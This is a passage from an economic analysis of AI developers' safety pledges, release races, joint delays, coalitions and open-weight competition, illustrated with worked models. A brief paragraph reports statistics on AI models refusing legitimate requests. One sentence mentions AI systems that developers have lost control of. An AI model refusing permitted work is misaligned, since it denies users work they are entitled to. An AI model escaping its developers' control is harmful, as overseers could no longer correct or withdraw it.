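Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.4, which is below its current level of 0.5. The developer can now add no safety and leave the specialist to supply the full 0.4. The developer's income falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it no longer has any safety costs, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2. The specialist's profit from safety falls to 0.04. The rule therefore reduces total safety from 0.5 to 0.4. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same kind of effect.

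Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule backfires whenever costs are quadratic and, without regulation, both companies would invest in performance and safety. Letting the companies negotiate their revenue shares after the rule is announced doesn't prevent the backfire.

This effect does not arise in Tsoy's model because downstream firms already top up safety to a fixed level without any rule, so a minimum below that level changes nobody's incentives. In Laufer's model, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives when there is no rule, so more work by the developer makes the finished product safer and brings in more revenue. A binding rule removes the developer's incentive to do more, because the specialist must then reach the same level whatever the developer does.

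How the developer earns money also matters. Laufer's developer receives a share of revenue and gains nothing by saving the specialist money. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing, so it can charge for part of what customers save on training. AI developers usually charge for usage, which is closer to Tsoy's fees. But a small customer who pays a list price doesn't negotiate a separate fee for a safer model, so a developer may still leave too much of the work to its customers.

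A rule that binds both companies can make both better off. If the developer must bring safety to 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, each earns 0.25 from safety instead of 0.1875, and safety doubles. Neither would do this alone, because each would bear the full cost of its extra effort and receive only half the revenue. A binding joint promise could replace the rule. Such a promise raises the profits of a developer and its business customer by increasing quality, while the carmakers, who were direct competitors, raised profits by holding quality down.

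### Minimum standards and the form of competition

Developers that compete directly can also promise to meet a common minimum standard. Whether this helps depends on why one of them was offering a less safe product.

*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) examines firms that pay a fixed cost for quality and then compete on price. Buyers differ in how much they will pay for quality. If two firms offered the same quality, price competition would eliminate their profits, so one of them chooses a lower quality. A minimum standard forces that firm to improve. The higher-quality firm responds by raising its own quality to keep the products different, but it can't fully restore the original difference. Because the products are more similar, the firms compete harder on price. Prices fall relative to quality, more consumers buy, and all consumers are better off.

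Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, changed the second stage to competition on quantity and found that a mild standard then reduces market welfare. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, explain the reversal: quantity competition is already fairly soft, so firms have less need to make their products different. Narrowing the quality gap adds to their costs without making them compete much harder.

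Lambertini and Tampieri (2011), in *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution*, calculate the effect of a standard that raises the lower quality by 10% when firms compete on quantity. The table compares their result with a solution for the same market under price competition, using the same 10% increase.

| Effect of raising the lower quality by 10% | Quantity competition | Price competition |
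|---|---|---|
| Lower quality as a share of higher quality, before the standard | 36% | 19% |
| Price per unit of quality, cheaper product | +1.0% | −1.8% |
| Share of consumers who buy | 72.5% to 72.3% | 78.7% to 79.1% |
| Total profits | −5.7% | −3.0% |
| Consumer surplus | +2.3% | +3.2% |
| Market welfare | −0.5% | +0.8% |

Without a standard, firms that compete on price make their products much more distinct than firms that compete on quantity do, so a standard corrects more wasteful differentiation. Under quantity competition, buyers gain as a group, but the cheaper product becomes more expensive relative to its quality and a few people stop buying. The firms lose more than buyers gain. Neither standard is collusive in effect, since profits fall in both cases.

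External harm can reverse Valletti's result. Lambertini and Tampieri assume that harm rises with the square of total output. Under quantity competition, the standard reduces sales slightly, and in their example this prevents enough harm to outweigh the loss of market welfare. But the harm in that example is very large, equal to 84% of market welfare before the standard, and the same standard would lower social welfare if the harm were less than about 70%. In their model, firms can't make each unit less harmful. A safety standard that did so could be worthwhile at much lower levels of harm.

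Valletti's result also depends on every buyer preferring the same product when prices are equal. In the running example, neither product is better for everyone. Both firms choose the same safety effort, and a standard slightly above that level raises market welfare whether the firms compete on price or quantity. A common standard may therefore benefit the public when developers' products suit different customers, even if the developers compete on quantity.

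Garella (2003), in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, combines differences in quality with differences in taste and finds that the quality leader may reduce its own quality when a minimum standard forces its rival to improve. The same happens in the running example, but the effect is small. If a regulator forces firm 2 to raise its effort by 1, firm 1 reduces its own by 0.03 under quantity competition and 0.04 under price competition.

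A standard can also discourage new competitors. Boccard and Wauthy (2004), in *Regulating Quality by Regulating Quantity*, suggest capping the established firm's sales instead. Without a cap, the entrant in their model chooses 4/7 of the established firm's quality, because a closer match would provoke a price war. A cap softens price competition, as in Krishna's model, so the entrant has less reason to keep its quality low. Buyers may pay more, but they get a better alternative to the established firm's product.

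A safety promise made before regulators set a standard can weaken that standard. In the model in Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell's *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, the higher-quality firm commits to a level of quality before the government acts. The regulator then sets a weaker standard than it would otherwise have chosen, and welfare falls. Similarly, an AI developer that commits to a safety level while legislators are still drafting the rules could end up with a less safe rival and weaker competition, even if it keeps its promise.

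## Commitments to delay training or release

Frontier developers also compete over when to release a model. Neither basic model covers this, because in both the firms already have a product to sell. To add delay to the running example, suppose the firms compete on quantity and each has a new model that buyers value at 1 more per unit than the current one. If both release, each earns 19.4 per period instead of 16. If only one does, it earns 20.6 and its rival earns 15.0.

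Now suppose that releasing the model this period instead of next costs each firm an extra 4, for rented computing power and a greater risk of lawsuits. If its rival waits, a firm earns 16.6 by releasing now and 16 by waiting. If its rival releases now, the firm earns 15.4 by releasing too and 15 by waiting. Both firms therefore release now and earn 15.4 each, although each would earn 16 if both waited.

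A joint promise to wait one period raises joint profits by 1.3 and leaves buyers worse off by 5.0, so it is collusive in effect. It improves social welfare only if it prevents more than 3.8 of external harm.

### When a single developer would release

This calculation assumes that everyone knows how dangerous the new model is. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study developers who have to find this out, and begin with the case of a monopolist.

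There are two periods, and the technology is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns the firm a profit of 1 in each period it is on sale and gives consumers a surplus of C. An unsafe product causes an accident that costs society D, of which the firm pays L in liability. If the firm releases in the first period, it learns whether the product is safe and can withdraw it before the second. If it waits, it runs a beta test, a trial before public release. A safe product always passes the test, and an unsafe one fails with probability β. Second-period payoffs have weight δ.

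Early release gives the firm an expected profit of:

(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL

Waiting, and then releasing only if the test finds nothing wrong, gives it:

δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

The firm therefore gains from early release if the difference is positive:

(1 − λ) − λL[1 − δ(1 − β)] > 0

Society's condition has the same form, with 1 + C in place of the profit of 1 and D in place of L:

(1 − λ)(1 + C) − λD[1 − δ(1 − β)] > 0

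The two conditions agree for every level of risk only if D/L = 1 + C, which can also be written as:

(D − L) / L = C / 1

A monopolist releases too early if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for is larger than the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. It releases too late if the first ratio is smaller. Making a developer pay for all the damage it causes would therefore make it too cautious, because it would bear the whole loss but receive only part of the gain. If consumers gain as much as the firm does, the firm should pay for half the harm.

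### Two developers and the race to release

Choi and colleagues then add a second developer. The two technologies have correlated risks because developers build their models in similar ways and may share flaws. With a correlation of ρ, the probability that both are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ). Firms that release at the same time split the market equally. If only one releases early and its product is safe, it keeps a share k > ½ of the market when its rival enters.

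A developer may have such a first-mover advantage because its users' data improves the product, because its best model helps build the next one, or because customers find it hard or expensive to switch. The size of the advantage is uncertain. Choi and colleagues cite work by Hagiu and Wright, who argue that feedback from user data can be weak when rivals can get similar data or when more data no longer improves the product.

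Suppose each technology is unsafe with probability 0.55, with a correlation of 0.8 between technologies. The beta test is perfect, the first mover's share is 0.8, the liability is 1, and both periods have equal weight. The table shows one firm's expected profit over the two periods.

| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 0.200 | 0.270 |
| Firm waits | 0.130 | 0.250 |

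Selling in the first period has an expected loss of 0.10, because a firm has a 45% chance of earning 1 and a 55% chance of paying 1. But a firm that releases first gains 0.3 of the later market if both products turn out to be safe, which happens 40% of the time. This expected gain of 0.12 exceeds the loss, so each firm releases early whatever its rival does, and each ends up with 0.200 instead of 0.250. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

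Correlation between the firms' risks makes the race more likely. A head start is valuable only if the rival later arrives with a safe product, and similar technologies are more likely to be safe together. If the risks in the example were independent, the head start would be worth only 0.06, and each firm would wait if it expected its rival to wait and release early if it expected its rival to release early. A promise to delay would then work as long as each firm believed the other's, because neither would gain by breaking it. With a correlation of 0.8, each firm would gain by breaking the promise, so it would need to be enforced.

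### Who gains from a joint delay

In this example, a joint delay raises the firms' combined profit by 0.10 and leaves consumers 0.45 worse off, because they lose one period's use of a product that may be safe. Whether society gains depends on how much harm an accident would do. The table assumes that C is 1 and compares accidents that do society 2 and 1.2 units of harm. Profits are already net of the compensation firms pay, so only the remaining harm is subtracted.

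| | Both release early | Both wait |
|---|---|---|
| Joint profit | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Uncompensated harm, accident cost of 2 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Social welfare, accident cost of 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Uncompensated harm, accident cost of 1.2 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Social welfare, accident cost of 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.00 |

The delay is collusive in effect in both cases. It improves social welfare if an accident costs more than 1.64 and reduces it otherwise. At a cost of 2, the liability of 1 satisfies the condition for a monopolist, so firms that maximize joint profit choose the date that is best for society, while competing firms move too early. At a cost of 1.2, the same liability is too high, so two coordinating firms would wait too long, and competition corrects this.

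Coordination doesn't help if liability is too low. Choi and colleagues show that when first-period sales are profitable on average, firms that maximize joint profit release early too. In the example, this happens if liability is below 0.82. Developers who expect to pay little for an accident, perhaps because it would bankrupt them, have no commercial reason to agree on a delay, however much damage the accident would do to others. Profit-seeking firms are therefore most likely to agree voluntarily on a delay when the danger would also cost them a lot of money.

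### When developers wait too long

Competition can also delay a release that society would want early. A developer whose technology resembles its rival's can let the rival release first and learn from the result at no risk to itself.

Suppose the two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60% chance of being unsafe. The beta test catches 75% of unsafe products, and the first mover's share is 0.6. If both firms release early, each earns 0.100. But a firm that waits while its rival releases earns 0.160, and the rival earns 0.040. Neither wants to go first, so both wait and each earns 0.069. If an accident costs society 2, social welfare is 0.40 if both release early and 0.275 if both wait.

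In this case the firms lose nothing by promising to delay, because they would have waited anyway. Under a more useful agreement, one developer would release first and the other would pay it between 0.03 and 0.09 for doing so. Together they would earn as much as if both had released, because a single release reveals everything there is to learn about both technologies.

The risk largely determines which distortion is possible. Choi and colleagues find three regimes when a period's profit equals the liability and both periods have equal weight. The table gives the boundaries between them for a first mover's share of 0.8.

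| Probability that a technology is unsafe | Possible difference between competition and joint-profit maximization |
|---|---|
| 50% to 62% | Race to the bottom |
| 62% to 73% | Insufficient entry: too few firms release early |
| Above 73% | None: no firm releases early in either case |

When the risk of an accident is below 50%, firms release early whether or not they coordinate. In the first two regimes, the distortion arises only for some values of test quality and correlation. These probabilities are high because the liability is so small. If an accident cost a developer 19 times one period's profit, first-period sales would lose money on average at any risk above 5%.

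The model also assumes that a developer can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage. Early release can then be a valuable experiment when beta tests are poor. Choi and colleagues find that if the second period counts twice as much as the first and tests catch half of unsafe products, a larger potential accident makes early release more attractive, because the same accident would do more damage later. This reasoning fails if the harm is irreversible, since a developer can't withdraw a system it has lost control of or model weights that have been stolen.

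In the main version of the model, two sellers charge the same price as one. When Choi and colleagues let competition slightly reduce the profit per customer, a race to the bottom became possible under a wider range of conditions if the first-mover advantage was strong.

### Races toward a shared catastrophe

Some recent models assume that an accident at one developer would ruin them all. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

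In this model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Firms in this position may welcome a rule that slows everyone down, because it removes the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. Their support for industry-wide rules is therefore poor evidence that they are acting in the public interest. According to UChicago News, a firm can also benefit from making a credible commitment on its own, because its competitors respond by slowing down. Speed is then a strategic complement, like prices in the basic model.

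More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers put some of them into safety, whereas with many firms they increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry, even if it slowed development.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the most capable system gets ahead of it. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the firms take no other damage into account.

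Suppose that profits grow by 6% a year if both firms race and by 3% if both advance only as fast as safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms are better off racing only if that risk is below 3% a year. A firm that speeds up alone gains more than this comparison suggests, because its rival stays behind. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find an intermediate range of risk in which both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria. They focus on equilibria in which firms respond only to current capabilities and safety, and lasting joint restraint is not an equilibrium of this kind when the risk is below that range, nor is racing at full speed when the risk is above it.

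Two developers may therefore pause at the same time without having agreed to do so. If the risk is high enough, each may pause because the danger to its own profits outweighs the gain from continuing. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race. The risk enters every competitor's payoff, so it cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a firm can lower the risk by holding back. If the same danger arrives whichever firm goes first, a firm has no reason to let its rival win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced system,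 so a leader reduces the risk to itself by pausing, but a firm that is far behind does not.

### How much slower a joint delay might be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the developers race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

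These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats 75% as the top of a plausible range. Under Gan's formula for the arrival date, to stretch 18 months to 69 while computing power keeps doubling every six months, developers would have to cut the share they devote to capability research from 50% to about 0.06%.

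Gan attributes most of the racing to the contest for commercial leadership. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and bearing only part of the risk it creates would lead a firm to give up a reduction of just 0.75 points. But Gan assumed rather than measured the contest's strength, choosing the level that makes firms devote half their computing power to research, so the contest accounts for everything the other two motives leave unexplained. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no contest strength produces the assumed behavior.

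The common rule also does not account for consumers. Buyers would wait more than four years longer for the most capable systems, although developers could use the idle research computers to serve more customers with existing models. A perfect cartel of developers would choose this rule, so comparing it with racing shows what developers would gain from coordinating, but not the full effect on society.

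Spending more on safety without slowing down helps much less in Gan's model. If every developer devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety, the risk under racing would fall only to 53.6%. Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each signatory still gains as much from moving faster.

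### Waiting periods and minimum standards

A government could require a delay, or developers could adopt one as a common rule. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) argues that mandatory waiting periods make AI less safe, while minimum standards can produce the best outcome for society. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Qi describes it as preliminary and incomplete. Some of its main results don't follow from its assumptions.

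In Qi's model, AI systems improve with development time, and better systems do less harm. The first firm to release gets 70% of the market and the second gets 30%. With the paper's baseline numbers, a monopolist would release at time 2.40, and the best time for society is 2.64. Competition makes a firm willing to release first as early as 0.38, because 70% of the market for a crude system at that time is worth as much as 30% of the market for a much better one at 2.40.

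Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38, in which case they would split the market and each earn 0.153. But a firm that let its rival go first and released at 2.40 would earn 0.215. One firm should therefore release early and the other late, as often happens in models of this type. Qi treats the release of four frontier models within about a week in November 2025 as striking confirmation of the theory, but the model's assumptions imply releases that are far apart.

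The claim about waiting periods has a similar problem. Qi assumes that a firm stops development when it announces a model and must then wait for a period Δ before releasing it. If it announces at time a, its profit is:

e^(−r(a + Δ)) × value of the model at time a × market share

Here r is the rate at which the firm discounts future profit. The waiting period multiplies every possible profit by the same factor, e^(−rΔ), whether the firm leads or follows, so it can't change which announcement date is best. In Qi's analysis, firms announce a worse model, and do so earlier by the length of the waiting period. Under these assumptions, however, they announce the same model at the same time as they would without a waiting period, and release it later.

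The effect on welfare also depends on whether the timing of announcements changes. By Qi's measure, social welfare is −0.59 under unregulated release, and a waiting period of 0.19 lowers it to −1.14. If the timing of announcements stays fixed, the same waiting period raises welfare slightly, to −0.58, because it postpones a release that does more harm than good. A review that freezes the model still takes up time the developer could have used to improve it.

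Qi's result on minimum standards holds for the baseline numbers. If no firm may release before its model reaches the quality expected at 2.64, both release at that point, because waiting past 2.40 lowers their profits. Each earns 0.357 instead of 0.215, so the firms would have a commercial reason to support the standard. If they chose a common date themselves, they would pick 2.40, which is only slightly earlier than is socially optimal.

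This close match between private and public interests also depends on the assumption that Qi's firms receive the entire value of their products, which leaves no consumer surplus to lose. In the example based on Choi and colleagues, consumers bear most of the loss from waiting. A model that leaves out consumer surplus will make almost any joint delay look better than it is.

### The number of developers

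Most of these models imply that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, spreading the same total resources across more firms shifts resources from safety toward speed. Gan finds that each developer races harder as the number of developers grows, if the industry's total risk at a given research share stays the same. If each new developer instead adds its own risk, individual firms may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

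Qi also finds that releases come earlier as more firms enter, and argues that market concentration improves safety. This result depends on the assumption that the first mover gets 70% of the market regardless of how many rivals it has. With three firms, each follower gets only 15%, so being first is much more valuable relative to following, and the time at which a firm is willing to release first falls from 0.38 to 0.17.

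One could just as reasonably assume that a new competitor takes customers from the leader too. If the leader's share stayed at 7/3 of each follower's, three firms would have shares of 54%, 23% and 23%. The release time would remain at 0.38, because it depends only on that ratio. Qi's result on the number of firms therefore comes from the assumption that new competitors take no customers from the leader.

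Having fewer developers would hurt buyers even if it slowed the race. In the running example, replacing two firms that compete on quantity with a monopolist lowers consumer surplus from 24 to 12.5 and market welfare from 56 to 37.5 in every period. A merger would therefore be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 18.5 of external harm per period. Under a joint delay, the firms still compete once they release, so the harm to buyers is temporary if the delay ends.

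Developers could also slow the race by sharing what they discover. Gan finds that if every developer immediately published its advances in capability, developers would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, since none could get ahead. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and rivals abroad can use whatever is published.

### Earlier race models and the windfall clause

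The modern literature began with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who argued in 2016 that competition to build advanced AI would push developers to sacrifice safety for speed, in a "race to the precipice." In their model, each developer makes a single decision, so none can respond when a rival slows down. Jensen and colleagues (2023) studied how safety subsidies and the price of computing power affect such a race.

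Another early proposal was to make winning less valuable. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which AI developers promise to donate a large share of any extremely high profits they earn from AI. It was mainly meant to spread the technology's benefits, but it can also affect when developers train or release their systems.

In the first example based on Choi and colleagues, suppose both firms promise to donate part of their second-period profits. The head start is worth 0.12 without the promise, and early release loses 0.10. If the firms donate more than about 17%, the head start is worth less than 0.10, and a firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too. If they donate more than about 58%, each firm waits whatever its rival does. The promise therefore delays release without any agreement on dates.

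A windfall clause has no such effect on prices or output in the basic models. If a firm gives away a fixed share of its profit, the output that maximizes its total profit also maximizes the part it keeps. The clause also doesn't reduce any nonfinancial reward for being first, so a developer that wants influence over how the world uses AI would still have a reason to race.

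## When only some developers commit

In a market with two developers, a safety commitment binds either one of them or both. AI has more than two developers, so several can commit while others, called outsiders, sell in the same market without committing. Whether a partial commitment is worthwhile depends largely on how the outsiders respond.

### Groups that compete on quantity

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980), in *Losses from Merger*, asked whether a group of firms gains by choosing its output jointly while the rest of the industry acts independently. They published the result in 1983 as *Losses From Horizontal Merger*. The result applies to cartels as well as mergers, because a merger that saves no costs changes only who decides how much to sell.

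Suppose five firms sell an identical product, and the price exceeds the cost of supply by 12 minus total output. Acting separately, each firm sells 2 units and earns 4. If two of them form a group, the market behaves as if it had four firms. The group and the three outsiders each sell 2.4 units and earn 5.76, but the group's two members have to share its 5.76.

| Firms in the group | Profit per member | Profit per outsider | Joint profit of all five | Consumer surplus |
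|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 5.76 | 23.0 | 46.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 40.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 7.2 | | 36 | 18 |

Four of the five firms have to join for the members to break even. Smaller groups lose profit because the outsiders produce more. When two firms cut their combined output from 4 to 2.4, the other three raise theirs from 6 to 7.2, so the price hardly moves. Salant and colleagues proved that with linear demand and constant costs, the break-even share is lowest in an industry of five, at 80%. With ten firms, nine have to join.

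In every row of the table, all developers' joint profits rise and consumer surplus falls, even when the group that commits loses money. Such a commitment is therefore still collusive in effect.

Profitable groups also tend to break up. Currarini and Marini (2014), in *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games*, describe the usual test of stability, which is that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. No group in the table passes this test. When all five firms restrain themselves, each earns 7.2, but a firm that left would earn 16.

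A public promise differs from a merger in that outsiders hear it before they decide how much to sell. Currarini and Marini also cover this case, in which the group acts as a Stackelberg leader. If the group promises a total output of X and there are k outsiders, its profit is:

X(12 − X) / (k + 1)

The group's combined profit is highest when its members sell 6 units in total, however many outsiders there are. Without a promise, two firms sell 4 units between them, so they would rather promise to sell more. Three firms already sell 6, so they have no reason to promise a different amount. Only a group of four, which sells 8, gains by promising to sell less. If its members cap their sales at 1.5 units each, each earns 4.5 instead of 4, and the one outsider earns 9.

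The products in this example are identical, but the threshold is similar when products differ. Suppose five firms face the demand used in the running example, where each extra unit a rival sells lowers a firm's price by 0.5. If two of them set output jointly, their combined profit falls by 4%. With three it falls slightly, and with four it rises by 11%.

### Groups that compete on price

*Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition* (Deneckere and Davidson, 1985) found that when firms with differentiated products compete on price, a group of any size gains by raising prices together, and larger groups gain more. Outsiders respond by raising their own prices, which sends some customers back to the group.

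The table shows this for the same five firms. Prices are above the cost of supply.

| Firms in the group | Members' price | Outsiders' price | Profit per member | Profit per outsider | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.67 | | 4.63 | 57.9 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.72 | 4.80 | 4.95 | 56.2 |
| 3 | 2.29 | 1.88 | 5.25 | 5.86 | 51.9 |
| 4 | 3.06 | 2.22 | 6.22 | 8.23 | 42.7 |
| 5 | 5 | | 8.33 | | 20.8 |

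Outsiders do better than members because they benefit from higher prices and also gain customers. Reitzes and Levy (1990) conclude in *Mergers and Free Riders in Spatial Markets* that each firm would prefer to let its rivals merge. In this example, though, an outsider that takes the existing group as given still gains by joining. The last outsider would earn 8.33 if it joined and 8.23 if it stayed out. A group that competes on price could therefore grow to include every firm, and no member would want to leave.

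In Reitzes and Levy's model, some outsiders benefit more than others. Firms are spread around a circle, and each customer weighs price against distance. If two neighboring firms out of five set prices jointly, their profits before fixed costs rise by 25%. The firms on either side of them gain 36%, but the firm farthest away gains only 17%. If frontier developers restrain themselves, most of the benefit to outsiders should likewise go to those whose models customers see as the closest alternatives.

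These results help to interpret a pledge that only some developers sign. Suppose two or three of five similar developers promise to restrict output. If the five compete on quantity, the signers would lose money, so higher prices can't be their motive. They might be worried about harm or lawsuits, or unable to sell more. If the five compete on price, we can't infer anything about the signers' motives from the others' absence, because the pledge is profitable even without them.

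A pledge that takes effect only once nearly every developer has signed could also be either collusive or meant to reduce harm. Profit-seeking firms that compete on quantity would insist on that condition to avoid losing sales to outsiders. Developers worried about harm might insist on it too, since sales that move to an outsider can do just as much harm.

### When harm moves to outsiders

In the two-firm example, firm 2 replaces 25% of the output firm 1 withdraws if they compete on quantity, and 29% if they compete on price. Under price competition, firm 2 would pick up half of firm 1's lost sales if it kept its own price unchanged, but it raises its price too.

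Total harm therefore falls unless a unit from firm 2 does more than 4 times as much harm as a unit from firm 1 under quantity competition, or more than 3.5 times as much under price competition.

A smaller difference can still defeat the purpose of the commitment, because society also loses the value of the units firm 1 no longer sells. Under quantity competition, the cut raises social welfare only if:

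h1 > 3 + 0.25 h2

Here h1 and h2 are the harms per unit from the two products. If the products are equally harmful, the threshold is 4, as before. If firm 2's product is twice as harmful, selling less of firm 1's product makes society better off only if that product does more than 6 of harm per unit.

When there are more outsiders, more of the harm shifts to them. Under quantity competition, if firm 1 faces four outsiders instead of one, they replace 57% of the output it withdraws, so total harm rises if their products are more than 1.75 times as harmful as firm 1's. If buyers see all five products as identical, the outsiders replace 80%, and the threshold falls to 1.25.

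Safeguards and output limits can therefore work against each other. Suppose firm 1 has a safeguard that removes 80% of the harm from its product, while firm 2 has none. Firm 2's product is five times as harmful, so if firm 1 also limited its sales, total harm would rise as customers switched to firm 2. The safeguard alone still reduces harm, because few customers leave and the rest get a safer product.

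Refusing legitimate requests also pushes customers toward outsiders. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If the safeguards still stop dangerous uses as reliably, the change benefits buyers and bystanders.

### Chinese laboratories and open-weight models

The outsiders that matter most for American developers are probably Chinese laboratories and the makers of open-weight models. These makers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that others can run it on their own computers. Many Chinese models are open-weight, but Amazon, an American company, also publishes one, and Alibaba, a Chinese company, sells Qwen4-Max only through its own service.

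Estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones depend on the measure. The most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo 177. Epoch AI, a research organization, found an average lag of four months on its general capabilities index during the first months of 2026.

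The lag is longer for cyber capabilities, which prompted many of the recent restrictions. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, is six to seven months behind the frontier. If frontier developers hold back an advanced cyber feature, attackers would probably have to wait about half a year for an open model with comparable abilities. The delay would give defenders temporary protection while they repair their software.

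The gap between American and Chinese models may be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, because the United States has tightened its chip controls and American developers have made it harder to train other models on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. Many observers believe distillation explains much of the Chinese laboratories' progress, although several of the laboratories dispute this.

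This disagreement affects how useful a pause would be. A joint pause of three months would let the best open models catch up with the frontier on general measures if they improve independently, but it would slow them too if they improve mainly by learning from frontier models. The shortage of chips also limits how many customers Chinese laboratories can serve themselves, at least in the short run, but it doesn't stop American companies from running Chinese open-weight models on American chips.

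It is uncertain whether an open model does more harm per use than a frontier developer's model. A company that runs the model itself can leave out the classifiers and monitors that a frontier developer would apply, which makes misuse easier, but a less capable model also gives an attacker less help. The missing safeguards probably matter more for well-known attacks, while the capability gap may still protect the public from the most advanced ones.

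### How far open models limit prices

Many companies can host the same open model, so competition should push its price close to the cost of running it. In the running example, suppose competing hosts supply product 2, the open model, at cost. If buyers value it as highly as firm 1's product, firm 1 charges 2.5 above cost, compared with 5 if it had the market to itself. If the open model is worse, so that the 10 in its demand equation falls to 6, firm 1 can charge 3.5 above cost.

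The open model limits harm reduction as well as prices. For each unit that firm 1 withdraws, buyers take half a unit more of the open model, whichever of the two values applies, so total harm rises if the open model is more than twice as harmful per unit as firm 1's.

Open models already compete for valuable work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. In October 2026, DeepSeek and MiniMax cut their prices again, and MiniMax claimed it had reduced costs by 70%, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

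Even so, frontier developers charge far more than some of their rivals. TecAdmin lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 and $4.50. A weaker model may need more tokens or attempts to finish the same job, which would narrow the gap. But customers who pay about nine times as much per output token presumably don't regard the products as interchangeable. Fable's price had just fallen by 20%, which is consistent with growing competition, though cheaper computing could also explain it.

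Open models therefore seem to limit prices mainly for work that frontier models could already do three or four months earlier. They do much less to prevent a joint price rise on the newest capabilities, especially in cybersecurity. Developers could gain from coordinating on those capabilities for a few months, but a longer restriction would lose much of its value as open models caught up.

Switching costs can prolong a developer's advantage. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company that builds an application on one developer's model learns to adapt that model more cheaply. If the company can't apply this knowledge to a rival's model, it may stay with the original developer even when the rival's is otherwise just as good.

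### Raising rivals' costs

So far outsiders have been free to ignore the commitment, but developers may also try to make it binding on everyone, for example by asking a government to write it into law. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman explained how a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises rivals' costs sufficiently more. The firm gains as soon as its rivals sell less, even if they stay in the market.

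In the running example, firm 1 profits from a rule under quantity competition if the rule raises firm 2's unit cost by more than 4 times as much as firm 1's. Under price competition, the threshold is 3.5 times.

Such differences are plausible. Suppose a rule requires both firms to screen every request, at a cost of 0.04 per unit for firm 1 and 1 per unit for firm 2, roughly the gap between Anthropic's newer classifiers and its first ones. Under quantity competition, firm 1's profit rises from 16 to 16.9, firm 2's falls to 12.1, and consumer surplus falls from 24 to 21.6. Joint profits fall, so the rule is not collusive in effect, but firm 1 gains at the expense of its rival and its customers.

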